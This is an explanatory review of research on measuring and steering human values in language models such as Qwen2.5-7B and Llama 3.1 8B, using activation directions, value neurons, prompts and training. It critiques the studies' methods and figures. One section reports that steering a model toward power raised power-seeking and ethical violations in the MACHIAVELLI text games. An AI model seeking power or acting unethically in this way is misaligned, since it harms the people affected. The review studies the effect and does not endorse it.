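The default direction for power made the words "strategic", "leadership", "industry" and "market" more likely, while the prompted direction also made "authority" and "dominance" more likely. Without an instruction, Qwen2.5-7B seems to express power mostly as business advice. This is very different from the questionnaire's portraits of people who want to command others, and the difference may help explain why power looks less unpopular in everyday answers than on the questionnaire.

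The default and prompted directions for tradition differ in a similar way. The part specific to the default one favoured words such as "famous", "tourist" and "romantic", while the part specific to the prompted one favoured "honoring", "respect" and "continuity". A model that describes an old city warmly may therefore appear to express tradition even if it does not support obedience to custom.

The method probably contributes to this. Without instructions, whether an answer expresses tradition depends heavily on the question. An answer about a historic town is more likely to express it than one about software, so subtracting the averages would capture some of the difference in topic as well as values. With instructions, the model can express tradition in answers to many more questions, so topic should matter less.

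Writing was also slightly more varied with default steering than with prompted steering. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.362, compared with 0.342. Unsteered answers showed the same pattern, so steering alone doesn't explain the difference.

None of this explains why power ranks low by default. Qwen2.5-7B has a usable direction for power as well as for universalism, so a low score doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. The direction shows how the model expresses power, but not how often. A better measure of the default profile would be the share of uninstructed answers that express each value, across questions that give every value a fair chance to appear.

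### Value neurons

Other research looks for values in smaller parts of a model. A neuron is a unit within a layer that produces a single number, and Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them in each layer. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for neurons linked to the four higher-order values.

They used GPT-4o to write 640 descriptions of people who hold a value or its reverse, and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. A model answered the questions while taking on the outlook in a description. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

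δ = (share of prompts with the value in which it was active) − (share of prompts with the reverse)

A neuron that was active in 60% of the prompts about valuing conservation and 52% of the prompts about the reverse would have a δ of 0.08. The researchers selected neurons with a δ of at least 0.03 in either direction. Fewer than 0.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons qualified, an average of at most about 57 per layer. Most were in the middle layers.

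To raise a value, the researchers multiplied the activations of its neurons by 1 + 2δ and removed any positive activation from neurons linked to the reverse of that value. To lower it, they swapped the two treatments. The neuron in the example would become only 16% more active, while an opposing neuron would lose all its positive activation, so much of the effect may come from suppressing the opposing neurons.

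Another language model then graded how strongly the answers expressed the value, from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Higher-order value | After raising | After lowering |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 |

Making the same changes to randomly chosen neurons had little effect, which is good evidence that the selected neurons influence the answers but weaker evidence that the values are located only in those neurons. Three existing methods for finding important neurons, none of them designed for values, also produced openness scores of 4.20 to 4.42 when used to raise openness. The published tables don't include a score for the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much of any score comes from the editing.

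The neurons may not be responsible for default values either. Su and colleagues found them by telling the model what kind of person to be, so some may help it follow instructions or play a role. The test prompt also asked the model to imagine it was a real person.

The number of value neurons found in a model depends on the method and the cut-off. Han and colleagues selected neurons whose output pointed along the value directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they counted between 5,663 and 36,929 neurons shared by default and prompted values, depending on how strict the cut-off was. Amplifying shared neurons raised questionnaire ratings by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.39 for neurons specific to default values and 0.86 for those specific to prompted ones. But when the researchers used an automated method to describe what the selected neurons respond to, only 5% to 9% had a recognisable connection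 to values.

### Prompts, reasoning and training compared

Most people who want to change a model's values would use a prompt or further training rather than edit its activations. Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, training on example answers, and preference training. They measured how far each value shifted on their survey-based scale from 0 to 1.

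| Model and value | Prompt | Reasoning | Examples | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, universalism | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Llama, self-direction | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Llama, tradition | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama, power | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| **Llama, average of ten values** | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Qwen, universalism | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
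| Qwen, self-direction | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, tradition | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, power | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| **Qwen, average of ten values** | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Training on examples had the largest average effect in both models, but in Qwen a prompt did almost as well. Preference training changed values less than training on examples did, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary preference data often contain little contrast between values.

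The figures show how far a value moved but not in which direction. They also don't match the paper's formulas, which divide the shift from training by the number of training examples. Under those formulas, a result of 0.84 would require a change far larger than the whole scale, so the table presumably shows the undivided shifts.

The researchers used these results to predict which working method would need the fewest resources for each value, then tested the predictions on a separate dataset. The predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases (70%). However, a prompt alone was enough in 17 cases, so always recommending one would have been right 85% of the time.

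On the separate dataset, the average shift produced by reasoning fell from 0.51 to 0.05 in Llama and from 0.24 to 0.08 in Qwen, while the averages for prompts barely changed. Reasoning therefore looks like an unreliable way to change a model's values. The figures for preference training are identical to three decimal places in both tests, so they appear to be the original results and not a new measurement.

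### Whether raising one value lowers its opposite

If a model represents universalism and power as opposites, as Schwartz's circle does, steering it towards one should push it away from the other. The size of this side effect depends on the cosine between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For two directions of equal length with a cosine of c, adding the first at strength α moves the activations by

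α × c

along the second. Han and colleagues compared their directions with published ones for altruism and forgiveness. The cosine between default power and forgiveness was −0.21. At a strength of 4, adding power would therefore also push the activations 0.84 of a length away from forgiveness, if the two directions were equally long.

The prompted direction for power was less opposed to these traits, with cosines of 0.09 for forgiveness and 0.23 for altruism. The altruism direction also came from prompts that assigned a personality, so the two probably overlap because both include something about playing a role, rather than because telling a model to value power makes it more altruistic.

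The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records when a player seeks power or acts unethically. The table shows the change from the unsteered model.

| Direction added | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Default power | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Prompted power | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Default benevolence | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Prompted benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |

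Steering towards benevolence slightly reduced power-seeking, as the circle predicts. This is also evidence that steering affects choices as well as self-descriptions. But the steered model was compared only with the same model before steering, so the result doesn't show whether a model steered towards power behaves like a person who values power. Such a person might seek influence at work and still avoid harming anyone.

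Zhang and colleagues found less evidence of a trade-off. They tried to raise power and tradition and to lower stimulation and universalism, one at a time, and reported that the other nine values stayed close to their original scores. They regard this as an advantage because a developer could correct one value without disturbing the rest. Under Schwartz's theory, however, a person who became much more committed to power would normally care less about universalism.

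The measure may explain some of this, because its scores are not centred, so one value can rise without any other falling. Value anchoring did produce the trade-off on the PVQ-RR, but it is less clear that every way of changing a value does.

### Whether tradition and power are harder to raise

Zhang and colleagues' figures support their description of tradition as deeply rooted, but not their similar description of power. A prompt shifted Qwen's power score by 0.33, more than it shifted universalism, conformity or security, which they class as easy to change with a prompt. They class power as needing training because training shifted it much further than the prompt did. On the separate dataset, a prompt alone shifted power in both models.

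The rule for deciding which values need training is applied inconsistently. For stimulation, training on examples had twice the effect of a prompt in Llama and 1.75 times the effect in Qwen, yet stimulation is classed as needing training only in Qwen.

Tradition was harder to change. On the separate dataset, prompts shifted it by only 0.19 in each model, the smallest shift for any value. In Qwen, no method shifted it by more than 0.23, and the researchers conclude that changing it would require further training on large amounts of text. Example training shifted it by 0.55 in Llama, so tradition isn't this hard to change in every model.

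The number of questions behind each score may exaggerate the contrast between stimulation and tradition. Every shift in stimulation's score is a multiple of one-eighth, so the score, like power's, seems to depend on very few questions. Tradition's shifts aren't limited to such large steps, so its score probably averages more questions and would move less even if the model's answers were equally easy to change.

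Steering also suggests that low values are not fixed. Across seven models, Han and colleagues found that steering tended to raise a value's score more when it started lower. The correlation between starting score and increase was −0.66 for default directions and −0.74 for prompted ones. They attribute this to a ceiling, since a model that already rates benevolence near 6 can't rate it much higher. Power usually starts low, so its score has more room to rise than most.

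Part of the correlation between a value's starting score and its rise is unavoidable, because the rise is the final score minus the starting score. If steering took every value to exactly 5.5, the correlation would be −1, even if the directions for low values were no more effective than the others. The result still suggests that a low default is not generally a barrier to change.

The neuron study doesn't establish whether tradition and power are harder to raise than other values, because it lacks scores for the unedited models. In all four models, conservation and self-enhancement, the groups that contain tradition and power, scored lower than the other two groups after edits to raise each group, but they may simply have started lower. Self-enhancement also had the widest gap between its raised and lowered scores in Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't suggest that it is hard to move.

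### Machine grading and larger models

Language models graded many of these results, though the multiple-choice questionnaire ratings came directly from the models tested. On 300 answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time about whether an answer expressed a value, with agreement ranging from 85% for self-direction to 98.3% for universalism. Agreement was lower when language models judged whether steering had made an answer express a value more strongly, with a kappa of about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge may also give higher scores to answers with obvious value words, which prompted directions make more common.

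Steering was much less reliable in the smallest model that Han and colleagues tested. At an α of 2, default directions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's questionnaire ratings by 0.80 in English but lowered them by 1.61 in Korean. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect in bigger models either. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling α from 2 to 4 reduced the effect of the prompted directions in English from 1.73 to 1.02. A method that works on one model may therefore need considerable adjustment for another.

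The largest model in these experiments was Qwen2.5-32B, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. Larger models may represent values more clearly, or may have had more training to resist changes to their usual behaviour. Outside researchers can't settle this for closed models, because steering requires access to activations, which companies don't normally provide. The developers could run the same tests, ideally with centred scores for all ten values and human judges for a sample of the answers.
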